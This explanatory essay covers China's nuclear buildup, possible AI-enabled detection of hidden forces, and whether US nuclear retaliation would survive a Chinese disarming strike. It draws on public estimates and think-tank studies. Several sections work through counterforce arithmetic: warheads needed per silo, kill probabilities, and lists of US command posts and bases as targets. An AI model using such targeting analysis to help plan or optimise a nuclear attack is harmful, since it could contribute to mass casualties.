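# China's nuclear buildup, AI-enabled sensing and the survival of US nuclear retaliation

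## The second strike and the forces that give the United States one

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to respond with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if the state making it could still retaliate after suffering a nuclear attack itself. Strategists call that retaliation a second strike, and they call it secure when no first strike could prevent it. The United States has long had a secure second strike, and its own safety and its promises to allies depend on keeping it.

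Some analysts ask how long the United States will keep its second strike, because China is quickly enlarging its nuclear arsenal and artificial intelligence may help a military find the submarines and truck-mounted missiles that have so far survived by hiding. If these developments together eliminated the American second strike, a Chinese lead in AI could turn into dominance over the United States. Even if they only seemed about to eliminate it, frightened governments might act in ways that made nuclear war more likely.

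### Why survival counts for more than numbers

A state with fifty warheads on submarines nobody can find has a better deterrent than one with a thousand warheads at three airfields. An attacker might hope to destroy all the warheads at the airfields in half an hour. If it attacked the state with the submarines, the fifty warheads would survive and the attacker would risk losing its largest cities.

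The surviving force does not have to be very big either. In the early 1960s the US Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, defined "assured destruction" as the ability to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry in retaliation. *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (Glaser and Fetter 2016) reports that US officials calculated that 200 one-megaton warheads would meet this standard, but counted mainly the effects of blast. (MAD is mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each of two rivals could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.) According to later estimates that included fire, about 70 such warheads would kill a fifth of the Soviet population, and about 40 would kill a fifth of the US population.

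McNamara's percentages marked roughly the point beyond which extra warheads would add little destruction. They did not measure what losses Soviet leaders would tolerate, and the prospect of far smaller losses might well deter a government.

A secure second strike also limits what a stronger rival can demand. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, discussed this limit on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. Winter-Levy gave the example of Russia, whose economy is about one-fifteenth the size of the US economy and whose conventional forces are far inferior. The United States can still push Russia only so far on matters Russia cares about, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war. Lalwani and Winter-Levy argued that a state with a large AI lead would face the same limit for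 as long as its rival could retaliate.

### Counterforce, disarming strikes and damage limitation

Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons and the command systems behind them rather than its cities, whether or not the attack succeeds. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to inflict unacceptable damage in return. Damage limitation aims only to reduce the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do, without expecting to eliminate it.

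Submarines best show how far limiting damage falls short of disarming an opponent. If eight were at sea with 90 warheads each, an attacker that sank six would destroy 540 warheads but still face 180. Even with a 90 per cent chance of sinking each boat, independently of the others, it would have only a 43 per cent chance of sinking all eight. In practice the outcomes would not be independent, because a single breakthrough in detection might expose the whole fleet, while a single mistaken assumption by the attacker might spare most of it.

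The United States and Russia have been the main states pursuing damage limitation. Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, describe US war plans that include the option of pre-emptive strikes on an adversary's nuclear forces, command systems and political leaders. They write that the other seven nuclear-armed states, including China, have not pursued counterforce capabilities. If that is right, China would have to change its nuclear aims, as well as acquire better equipment, to carry out a disarming strike.

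Glaser and Fetter considered the opposite case, an American attack on China, which in 2016 had about 45 missiles able to reach US cities. The United States would have attacked China's forces on land and at sea, attacked the command system that launches them, and used missile defences against any missiles China still fired. Glaser and Fetter advised against preserving this capability, both because they expected China's growing force of mobile missiles to erode it and because they thought it would be worth little even if it worked. Others disagree about its worth, and the same dispute arises over what a partial advantage would bring China. A Chinese attack on the United States would use the same methods, but against well over a thousand deployed warheads.

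### The American force

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the United States has maintained a "triad" since the early 1960s, made up of land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (those with a range above 5,500 km), missiles on nuclear-powered submarines, and long-range bombers. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, the most detailed public count, estimates a stockpile of about 3,700 warheads (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, Federation of American Scientists, 2026). About 1,770 of these are deployed, which here means mounted on missiles or stored at air bases ready for loading. Roughly 100 of the deployed warheads are bombs at bases in Europe. The table shows the rest.

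| Part of the force | Missiles, boats or aircraft | Deployed warheads | Location on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo-based missiles | 400 Minuteman III | 400 | 450 silos in five states, 50 of them empty |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 14 Ohio-class boats with up to 20 missiles each | about 970 | eight to ten boats at sea, the rest in port or under repair |
| Bombers | 19 B-2A and 46 nuclear-capable B-52H | about 300 | three air bases |

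Silos cannot move and their locations are known, so their survival depends on hardened construction and on how many there are. Acton and Panda write that planners generally assign two warheads to each enemy silo to be confident of destroying it. By that rule, attacking all 450 US silos would take 900 warheads, while the US Department of Defense put China's whole stockpile in the "low 600s" in 2024. The 450 include 50 empty silos, which an attacker could not safely ignore because the Air Force can load stored missiles into them.

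Each Minuteman now carries one warhead, but some could carry two or three, which would double the total number of warheads to about 800. New START, the treaty that capped US and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026. On 3 March the Air Force flew a Minuteman III with two test warheads, according to NukeWatch's *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026), a digest by a disarmament group.

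The United States can also launch the missiles once sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands, an option called launch on warning. If the order goes out in time, the attacker's warheads strike what the National Security Archive calls "empty holes in the ground". Declassified documents published by the Archive show that US officials were considering the idea in the late 1950s. The first early-warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, and satellites made the option more robust in the early 1970s.

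US officials usually use the term "launch under attack" and describe it as an option they retain. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* quotes Robert Scher, an assistant secretary of defense under President Obama, who argued that the option deters because no adversary can be certain of destroying the missiles on the ground. *Launch Under Attack*, in War on the Rocks, argues against the option, saying that it leaves a president between zero and 20 minutes to judge whether a warning is real and that enough silos would survive to make the risk unnecessary. *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, in the same magazine, defends it as a way to preserve the force.

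More than half of the deployed warheads are on submarines, which survive by hiding. Eight boats are based at Bangor in Washington state and six at Kings Bay in Georgia. Eight to ten are usually at sea. Kristensen and colleagues believe that four or five of these are on "hard alert" in their patrol areas, and that the others could reach full alert within hours or days. Patrols last 77 days on average, and more than 60 per cent take place in the Pacific. The boats' Trident missiles can fly more than 12,000 km, so a boat can reach its targets from almost anywhere in a huge expanse of ocean. Twelve quieter Columbia-class submarines will replace the present fleet, but the first may not arrive until March 2029.

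A submarine normally carries about 90 warheads, but 20 missiles with eight warheads each would bring the total to 160. The boats have 24 launch tubes, four of which the Navy took out of use to meet New START limits. With all 24 filled, a submarine would carry 192 warheads, close to the "as many as 200" that Winter-Levy mentioned to 80,000 Hours.

We can roughly estimate the damage a few surviving submarines could do. The most common submarine warheads have yields of 90 or 455 kilotons. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so a 90-kiloton warhead counts for about a fifth of a one-megaton warhead. A boat carrying ninety of these smaller warheads would therefore equal about 18 one-megaton warheads, and four such boats would equal about 72. That is around the number that would have killed a fifth of the Soviet population, according to the estimates that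 included fire. China has far more people than the Soviet Union had, so killing the same fraction of its population would require a different number. But a single boat could still hit dozens of Chinese cities, and it is hard to imagine a government finding that acceptable.

Bombers survive by getting away from their bases, which takes time. They normally carry no nuclear weapons, and only two bases, Minot in North Dakota and Whiteman in Missouri, now have storage for them, though the Air Force plans to have five such bases by the 2030s. War plans assign nuclear missions to about 60 bombers, and fewer are fully operational on a given day. Since 2019 crews have practised scattering to many smaller airfields, some of them in Canada, as they would in a crisis to give an attacker more targets. However, Kristensen and colleagues note that an adversary with enough long-range weapons could strike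 many airfields at once, or could find the aircraft faster than the Air Force can launch them. A surprise attack in peacetime would probably catch most of the bombers on the ground.

China and Russia put some of their intercontinental missiles on mobile launchers, heavy vehicles that carry, raise and fire a missile and can move between hiding places. The United States has no mobile land-based missiles. Winter-Levy's explanation is that Americans would not accept nuclear missiles being driven around near their cities. In 2023 a congressionally mandated commission on the US strategic posture urged the government to consider road-mobile missiles, but the United States still has none. AI that could pick out missile trucks from satellite images would therefore threaten the Chinese and Russian deterrents directly but hardly threaten the American one.

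All three parts of the force depend on nuclear command and control, which consists of the sensors, command posts and communications that leaders use to learn of an attack and order a response. John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate components of this system. An attacker that could not find US submarines might hope to keep them from firing by blocking the order.

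### What an attacker would have to do

Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a state could take away a rival's second strike in three ways. It could destroy the rival's whole arsenal in what strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the rival's command networks so that no order to retaliate gets through. Or it could build missile defences strong enough that the threat of retaliation no longer deters it.

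Any one of these would be enough if it worked perfectly. Since that is unlikely, an attacker would combine them and hope that each made up for the failures of the others. Even the combination would leave little room for failure. If eight submarines at sea carry 720 warheads, a strike eliminates nine-tenths of them, and missile defences stop half of the rest, 36 warheads still arrive.

Against the actual American force, a disarming strike breaks down into five tasks, which the attacker would have to complete together:

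- Destroy the silos, the bombers and the submarines in port before their missiles and aircraft leave.
- Find the submarines at sea and destroy them, all at nearly the same time, before the survivors can fire.
- Find and destroy any mobile launchers. The United States has none today, but it could build some.
- Cut or delay command, so that leaders learn of the attack too late or cannot reach the crews who would respond.
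- Intercept the warheads that the surviving forces launch.

Some writers think AI could make such a strike possible. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could upset the logic that has deterred great powers since the late 1950s, and that a successful first strike could start and end a war within hours. An AI lead here means an advantage in AI capability large enough to speed up one state's military research, production or intelligence relative to its rival's. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) asks whether AI with broadly human-level abilities would break the framework of deterrence. But *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) finds it highly unlikely that a threat to the submarines, which matter most, will emerge in the coming decades.

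However, a disarming capability could do harm even if it were incomplete, and perhaps even if it did not exist. Shanahan warns that AI able to locate submarines or mobile launchers reliably could make a state less confident that it could retaliate, and so increase the incentive to strike first. Leaders who merely believed that a rival was close to such a capability might feel some of the same pressure. Would a lead in AI enable China to complete the list of tasks, or would the attempt, and American fear of it, mainly raise the risk of nuclear war?

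## The size, readiness and purpose of China's nuclear buildup

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads, of which roughly 410 are for missiles that can reach most of the continental United States. The whole stockpile is smaller than the 900 warheads that an attack on every US missile silo would take. But it has more than doubled since 2019, and China has built or begun about 350 new missile silos, most of which may still be empty. How far China could threaten US forces on land will depend largely on what it puts in them.

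### The force in 2026

The table shows how Kristensen and colleagues divide the force. It leaves out about 19 warheads that China has probably made for launchers not yet in service.

| Part of the force | Launchers | Warheads | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-fuel missiles in new desert silos (DF-31B) | 320 silos | about 150 | continental United States |
| Liquid-fuel missiles in silos (DF-5) | 23 silos | 71 | continental United States |
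| Intercontinental missiles on mobile launchers (DF-31A, DF-31AG, DF-41) | 132 vehicles | 188 | most of the continental United States |
| Intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers (DF-26) | 300 vehicles | about 100 | Guam, Northeast Asia, India |
| Submarines (Type 094) | 6 boats with 12 missiles each | 72 | the northwestern United States, from northern Chinese waters |
| Bombers (H-6N) | 20 aircraft | 20 | regional |

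The first three rows add up to 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, more than the United States has, but that total includes empty silos. Kristensen and colleagues think a little over 300 of the 475 have missiles, while the Pentagon counts 550 launchers and 400 missiles. The warheads are also unevenly spread. Forty of the launchers hold missiles that can carry three or five warheads each, and if fully loaded, those missiles would carry 144 of the 409 intercontinental warheads.

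China began building its three desert silo fields in 2020, with 120 silos near Yumen, 110 near Hami and 90 near Yulin. The silos are about three kilometres apart, so a single warhead would be unlikely to destroy two. They are also too far inland for US conventional cruise missiles to reach. China is building another 30 silos for DF-5 missiles in mountains farther east. If it eventually puts a single-warhead missile in every desert silo, its intercontinental force will have about 600 warheads, well short of 900.

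The submarines add less to China's nuclear force than one would expect from a fleet of six. The Pentagon describes their patrols as "near-continuous", which seems to mean that one boat is at sea some of the time. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed all six in port, four at their base on Hainan Island and two at a shipyard. By one estimate, the first boats of the class were about a hundred times louder than the quietest American and Russian ones, so in a war China would probably keep its submarines in protected waters close to home. Their missiles cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea. The H-6N bombers cannot reach it either, and a longer-range stealth bomber, the H-20, is still in development.

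### How outsiders count the warheads

China has never disclosed the size of its arsenal, so Kristensen and colleagues estimate it from the number of launchers. They count silos, garages and submarines in commercial satellite images, which is easier because the Chinese military tends to build its bases to standard layouts. They compare the results with military parades, Chinese military writings, US government statements and private conversations with officials. Then they assume a number of warheads for each launcher. The DF-26 missile, for example, can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and they assume that a third of its launchers have a nuclear role.

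This method gives a total of about 460 warheads if none are assigned to the new silos, compared with the Pentagon's total in the "low 600s" for 2024. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to those silos, although they have seen no widespread loading of missiles there. They conclude that China has probably made many warheads for missiles it is still putting into service.

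The figure of 620 is therefore a weaker check on the Pentagon's figure than it looks, because it is partly based on that figure. *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also estimates 620 warheads, but this is not a third independent count, because Kristensen and Korda have written the institute's chapter on nuclear forces. They warn that reports in this field can end up confirming one another circularly.

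### Where the numbers are heading

In 2020 the Pentagon put China's nuclear warhead stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to double within ten years, but it doubled in about two. The Pentagon then forecast 1,000 warheads by 2030 and, in its 2022 report, about 1,500 by 2035. The Pentagon still expects more than 1,000 by 2030 but has not repeated the 2035 figure.

Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon made both forecasts by extending past growth in a straight line. The stockpile grew from the low 200s in 2019 to just over 500 in 2023, an increase of nearly 80 warheads a year. At that rate it would pass 1,000 in 2030 and reach about 1,450 in 2035. A straight-line projection does not account for how many silos China will fill, how many warheads each missile will carry, or how much plutonium China can make.

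In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China's warhead production had slowed. The earlier rate was about 100 a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). China would have to add about 85 a year to grow from 620 warheads in mid-2026 to 1,000 by the end of 2030, so the forecast assumes that production will pick up again. Korda (2026) still considers 1,000 increasingly plausible in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, given how much China has built in the past five years.

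US forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the growth of China's nuclear arsenal. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected China to have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it expected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the number the Pentagon reported that year. The forecasts made around 2020 were too low.

The supply of plutonium, which most modern warheads use in their first stage, could limit the arsenal's growth in the 2030s. China stopped making it in quantity for weapons decades ago. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated in 2023 that China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium available for weapons. Kristensen and colleagues think these stocks could support about 1,000 warheads, or just under three kilograms of plutonium each.

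China is building facilities that could produce plutonium for more warheads. By some estimates, two fast-breeder reactors at Xiapu, on the southeast coast, could yield over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for 80 to 110 warheads at three to four kilograms each. But the first reactor has had a long period of testing, the Pentagon reported in December 2025 that the second was still under construction, and China has yet to finish most of the plants that would separate plutonium from the used fuel. China says the reactors are purely civilian. It stopped reporting its separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency after 2017.

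China could make more warheads than its plutonium supply alone would allow by using highly enriched uranium, which can replace some or all of the plutonium in a warhead. It reportedly started up two large enrichment plants in 2023, at Emeishan and Lanzhou. Hui Zhang, a specialist on China's nuclear programme at Harvard's Belfer Center, considers fissile material a weaker constraint than analysts often assume (Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*).

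Some critics think all these estimates are far too low. In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official, says the reported slowdown makes no sense while China is loading new silos. Schneider notes that the Federation of American Scientists counted 30 armed silos in early 2025 and the Pentagon counted more than 100 that December, which would mean at least 70 new warheads on those missiles alone. However, the two organisations used different evidence. China could also have made the warheads earlier, or loaded the missiles without them.

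Schneider also cites the analyst Richard Fisher's forecast that China will have 6,328 to 8,260 warheads by 2035. If the two reactors together produced 330 kilograms of plutonium a year from now until 2035, China would have about six tonnes in all, enough for only 1,500 to 2,000 warheads at three to four kilograms each. To reach Fisher's range, it would need far more plutonium than anyone has reported, or thousands of warheads that use mainly uranium.

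### How quickly China could fire

Most Chinese warheads are not on missiles. Kristensen and colleagues think about 34 may have been on missiles in January 2026, but are very unsure of the number. China keeps the rest in regional depots and in a hardened store in the Qinling mountains, under the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces. In a crisis, the commission would raise the alert in stages and release warheads to the missile brigades before ordering any launch.

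This arrangement suits a country that expects some warning. Kristensen and colleagues argue that a nuclear attack on China would probably follow weeks of tension or a conventional war, which would leave time to mount the warheads. With launchers in tunnels across vast mountain ranges, they add, no attacker could be sure of preventing all retaliation, even if China kept nothing on alert. (How well the United States could find the launchers once they left the tunnels is a separate question.)

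China nevertheless appears to be preparing part of its force to fire much sooner. The Pentagon believes that China wants an "early warning counterstrike", its term for launch on warning. It says that China has probably loaded more than 100 of the desert silos with missiles "very likely intended to support" such a counterstrike (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025). Kristensen and colleagues could not confirm the loading in images from several commercial satellite companies. Korda suggests that the Pentagon may be relying on informants or intercepted communications.

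The warning system is further along. China probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025. According to the Pentagon, they can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, after which large ground radars can confirm the detection. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, but Kristensen has estimated that Chinese leaders would have only a couple of minutes to deliberate.

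The Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, has also practised launching quickly. In a November 2021 exercise, umpires told a battalion that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes. Its commander launched immediately instead of trying to escape. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024, and that the Pentagon had noted a similar test in September 2023.

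Some Chinese experts hope that AI will help tell real attacks from false alarms. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* warns that this optimism, along with Chinese interest in merging data from different sensors, could weaken the basic safeguard that two independent kinds of sensor must agree before anyone treats an alarm as real.

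Launch on warning requires missiles that already carry their warheads when the warning comes, as well as satellites and drills. China would therefore have to keep warheads on some silo missiles, at least during a crisis, and its leaders have reason to hesitate. In 2023 they removed the Rocket Force's commander and political commissar after a corruption investigation and replaced them with officers from the navy and air force. Early in 2024 US intelligence reported that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly. That spring more than 30 silos at Yumen were covered with camouflage, probably for repairs, and the Pentagon thinks the repairs made the force readier. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that Xi would normally hand warheads to a force whose leaders he has just purged.

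### No first use

China has pledged since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it repeated the pledge in a white paper in November 2025. A disarming strike on the United States would break that pledge.

Outsiders cannot verify China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but they can look for signs that China is preparing to drop it. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) lists several. China has shown two of them by mounting more warheads on missiles and putting some units on higher alert, though both steps would also help a country that wanted to retaliate quickly. Other signs are missing. In its launch exercises, the Rocket Force assumes that an enemy has already used nuclear weapons, and troops practise in simulated radioactive contamination. The government left the pledge out of a white paper in 2013, which caused alarm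 abroad, but restated it in 2019 and 2025. Chinese writers who want to abandon it remain a minority.

China's no-first-use pledge may not hold in every situation. A Chinese military text from 2004 recommends nuclear threats in response to some conventional attacks, including attacks on nuclear power stations and major cities. Chinese officials have said privately that China might use nuclear weapons if an enemy struck its nuclear forces with conventional ones. The Pentagon believes that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat over Taiwan endangered the Communist Party's rule. A government might do any of these things when cornered, so they are little evidence of whether China would plan a disarming strike from a position of strength.

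Launch on warning makes the pledge even more ambiguous, because China would fire before any enemy warhead had exploded. A 2013 text from China's Academy of Military Science describes this as consistent with no first use. Fu Cong, a former head of arms control at the Foreign Ministry, has said it would violate the policy.

### The dispute over a test in 2020

The United States now accuses China of secret nuclear testing. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), the US under secretary of state for arms control says China carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. DiNanno adds that China hid its testing by "decoupling", which usually means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock.

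The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban recorded two small seismic events near China's Lop Nur test site that day, but it could not determine their cause with confidence. The Norwegian monitoring centre NORSAR reported that the data did not rule out a small natural earthquake. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the accusation "entirely groundless" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*, 2026). Satellite images show new tunnels and drilling at Lop Nur, which would be useful for a test but do not prove that one took place. US officials have released no further evidence.

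Tests could help China develop warheads small enough to fit several on a missile that now carries one. They could also help it develop weapons for limited use. The Pentagon believes that China is probably pursuing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, which the DF-26 missile would be suited to carry. But China might not need tests to make such warheads. Kristensen and colleagues note that it could disable the second stage of an existing warhead, leaving only the first stage's smaller explosion, much as the United States did with one of its submarine warheads.

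### Why China is building

Zhang thinks China is still following its old standard, a reliable ability to strike back, but now has to meet it against a stronger adversary. China designed its force of the 1980s to hit Soviet cities and stopped expanding it once it could do so. That force could barely have retaliated against the United States, which was then almost an ally. After 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as the main threat. They worried above all that a US first strike would destroy most of their missiles and that missile defences would stop the rest. Zhang dates the decision on the size of the new force to the military reforms of 2015–16. Taylor Fravel, Henrik Stålhane Hiim and Magnus Langset Trøan argued similarly in 2023 that US strategy was fuelling the growth of China's arsenal.

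On this view, even the fixed silos make sense. They are easy to find on satellite images, but destroying all 350, whether full or empty, would take 700 warheads, about two-fifths of those the United States has deployed.

The Heritage Foundation's *China 2035* objects that China cannot simply be reacting to US forces, because it kept its arsenal small during the Cold War while the superpowers built enormous ones. Zhang's history offers an answer, at least for the later Cold War, when China was worried about Moscow and needed only enough warheads to hit some Soviet cities.

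Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment gives more weight to politics. According to Semafor's summary of his view, Chinese leaders believed their country's apparent weakness was inviting American pressure, and they wanted to undermine US confidence in its overall dominance. On this account, a larger arsenal would make Washington take China more seriously even if the added weapons had no new military use. Chinese military doctrine gives nuclear weapons a role in "strategic counterbalance", which Kristensen and colleagues read as offsetting US military advantages and perhaps shaping the wider balance of power. Zhao also thinks that Xi's small circle of loyalists has shut out much of the expert debate that might once have restrained the buildup.

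In Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe*, Zhao writes that Beijing expects the United States to remain the superior nuclear power. He says China plans to rely on conventional strength in East Asia and to use its nuclear weapons to deter American nuclear escalation. He does not conclude that China wants to fight a nuclear war.

Senior US officials think China has larger aims. DiNanno says China is pursuing an arsenal "close to that of the United States and Russia". Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said in February 2026 that China "may achieve parity within the next four or five years", according to Newsday. Dawn's *US says China ‘massively expanded’ nuclear arsenal* (2026) noted that Yeaw did not explain what he meant by parity.

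How fast China would have to build to reach parity in five years depends on how parity is defined. To match the US stockpile of 3,700 warheads, China would have to add more than 600 a year, about six times its fastest known rate. To match the 1,550 deployed warheads that the expired New START treaty allowed the US and Russia each, it would have to add about 185 a year and also take most of its warheads out of storage. Some officials say they care less about totals than about which weapons are ready and how China could use them, but that is not a claim about parity.

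The officials' fear of coercion is easier to support, since China could threaten its neighbours with far fewer weapons than the United States has. The Pentagon thinks that low-yield warheads would let China deter conventional military action as well as nuclear attack. Cheng finds that Chinese writers have become more confident that a nuclear exchange could stay limited, and that some want more ways to respond if the United States used small nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan. China could also use weapons built for that purpose to make threats.

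Much of the evidence fits all of these explanations, because a government would want silos, early warning and more warheads whether it feared a first strike or wanted prestige or leverage. The mix of weapons is better evidence for distinguishing between them. Parity would require plutonium and uranium production far beyond what 1,000 or 1,500 warheads need, and probably several warheads on each silo missile. If coercion were the main aim, we would expect China to deploy low-yield warheads, rehearse nuclear strikes with the DF-26 and issue public warnings about limited nuclear use. Cheng found no increase in nuclear DF-26 exercises and no such warnings. She also found no Chinese writers calling for parity, but that is weak evidence, because Zhao reports that many senior officials and experts do not know what the leadership is planning.

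The evidence so far best supports the view that China is building a force to survive an attack and strike back, though a desire for status may help explain the force's size. Numerical parity is the least supported goal, but China has not said at what level it will stop. Zhang expects the eventual size to depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds. If he is right, American restraint should slow the buildup, whereas a China seeking parity would keep building. This cannot be tested while the United States is strengthening its own forces, because either motive would then lead China to build more.

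## Striking US silos, bases and command before they can respond

A larger arsenal would mainly increase China's ability to attack the 450 American missile silos. About 20 warheads would be enough to attack the submarine ports, main bomber bases and chief command posts, and in 2016 China already had more than twice that many missiles able to reach US cities.

### The fixed targets

The silos lie in three fields, run from air bases in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota. Each field has 15 launch control centres, each with a crew responsible for ten silos. The submarines have two home ports, and the bombers have three main bases. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of US nuclear command by a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, describes four main command posts at fixed sites: a centre inside the Pentagon, another under the White House, and bunkers at Raven Rock in Pennsylvania and Cheyenne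 Mountain in Colorado. The headquarters of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, is a fifth.

That comes to 505 targets. An attacker assigning the usual two warheads to each would need 1,010 warheads, 900 of them for the silos. Early-warning radars, reserve airfields and radio transmitters would add more targets.

An attacker could use fewer warheads by targeting the launch control centres instead of the silos. Destroying all 45 centres would take 90 warheads and leave the missiles intact but without crews to fire them. The United States guards against this with E-6B aircraft, which can send launch commands to the silos. Kristensen and colleagues report that the Air Force plans only 24 centres for Sentinel, the missile due to replace Minuteman. The Air Force is also considering precast concrete silos, which would be cheaper to build but probably less resistant to blast.

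### What 620, 1,000 or 1,500 warheads could do

Suppose one warhead has a probability p of destroying a silo, after allowing for missiles that fail, warheads that miss and silos that withstand a near miss. The silo survives one warhead with probability 1 − p and n warheads with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that n warheads destroy it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.8, two warheads have a 96 per cent chance of destroying the silo and three have a 99.2 per cent chance.

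Nobody outside China can say what p is for Chinese warheads against American silos, so 0.8 is only an illustration. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* calls the silos highly survivable against anything short of multiple strikes by high-yield warheads, which would suggest a lower p.

The table uses a value of 0.8 and assumes that the attacker aims two warheads at each silo and cannot tell which 50 silos are empty. For each stockpile, it shows an attack with every warhead and one with only two-thirds of them, about the share that can now reach most of the continental United States.

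| Chinese stockpile | Warheads available | Silos attacked | US silo missiles left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 620 | 310 | 135 |
| 620 | 410 | 205 | 225 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 450, with 100 warheads to spare | 16 |
| 1,000 | 660 | 330 | 118 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 450, with 600 to spare | 16 |
| 1,500 | 990 | 450, with 90 to spare | 16 |

China would therefore reach an important threshold somewhere between 1,000 and 1,500 warheads, when it could assign two to every silo without using its regional weapons. It could do a lot of damage before then. An attacker short of warheads would destroy more silos by sending one to each. An attack with 410 warheads would leave about 110 missiles if one went to each silo, compared with 225 if two went to each silo targeted.

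Destroying the last few missiles is harder. Sending three warheads to each silo would take 1,350 warheads and still leave about three missiles on average, each carrying a warhead of at least 300 kilotons. If each warhead had a 70% chance of destroying its silo instead of 80%, sending two per silo would leave an average of 36 missiles.

The formula also treats each warhead as an independent trial, which probably overstates the attacker's chances. A fault in the guidance system could make a whole class of missiles miss, and the first explosion at a silo could destroy or deflect the second warhead. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes a 2006 study in which the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modeled an American first strike on Russia. They assigned 2,890 warheads to 799 targets, or about 3.6 each. At that ratio, an attack on the 505 American targets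 would take more than 1,800 warheads.

China could not launch any of these attacks immediately, because it keeps nearly all its warheads in storage. It would first have to move hundreds of them by road or rail and fit them to missiles. Kristensen and colleagues cite research suggesting that crews would fit the warheads on site at the new silo fields and at regional bases for other brigades. US intelligence would have a good chance of noticing these preparations, and the United States could then send more submarines to sea and disperse its bombers. It would have less warning if China started keeping many warheads on missiles in peacetime, because there would be less preparation to detect.

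An attack on the silos would also use up most of China's arsenal. If China had 1,000 warheads and fired 900 at silos, it would have 100 left to deter American retaliation and to deter Russia and India.

Extra warheads would not help China destroy the submarines at sea. A warhead aimed at the wrong part of the Pacific has no chance of destroying one (p = 0), so firing more of them leaves the combined probability, 1 − (1 − p)^n, at zero. Even if China destroyed every silo, port and bomber base, eight submarines with about 720 warheads would remain.

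Pimpale suggests that a president who had lost almost all US nuclear forces, but still had most US cities, might reasonably negotiate instead of launching a weak retaliation that invited the destruction of those cities. The argument has some force if only a few warheads survive. With 720 left, the president could hit a great many military targets and still threaten Chinese cities. An attack on the silos might also kill millions of Americans, mostly through fallout, which would make restraint much harder to defend.

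### Facing Russia and China together

Russia can probably already strike every US silo, as China might be able to do in the 2030s. The New START treaty allowed Russia 1,550 deployed warheads, enough to send two to every silo and have 650 left. Moscow's arsenal was far larger during the Cold War (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, 2026). The United States has lived with vulnerable silos for decades and has relied on its submarines to make attacking the silos pointless. A Chinese arsenal of 1,500 warheads would give a second country the ability to make this attack, but it would not make the submarines easier to find.

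If Russia and China attacked together, they could split the 900 warheads between them. China's current intercontinental force could supply nearly half. But they would have to agree on a secret plan, time their strikes to within minutes of each other, and trust each other to take part, even though each would have reason to hold back and let the other absorb the retaliation.

China might instead wait until the United States and Russia had fought a nuclear war, and then make demands of whatever was left. To deter that, the United States would need to keep some nuclear weapons in reserve throughout that war. A submarine gives away its position when it fires, so planners would probably want to hold back whole submarines rather than a few missiles on each.

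How many weapons the United States needs depends on what it wants them to do. If four submarines are enough to threaten one country with unacceptable damage, eight could threaten two at once. Destroying both China's and Russia's nuclear forces would take many more weapons. Targeting China's 350 new silos alone would use almost every warhead on those eight submarines, leaving few for Russia's silos.

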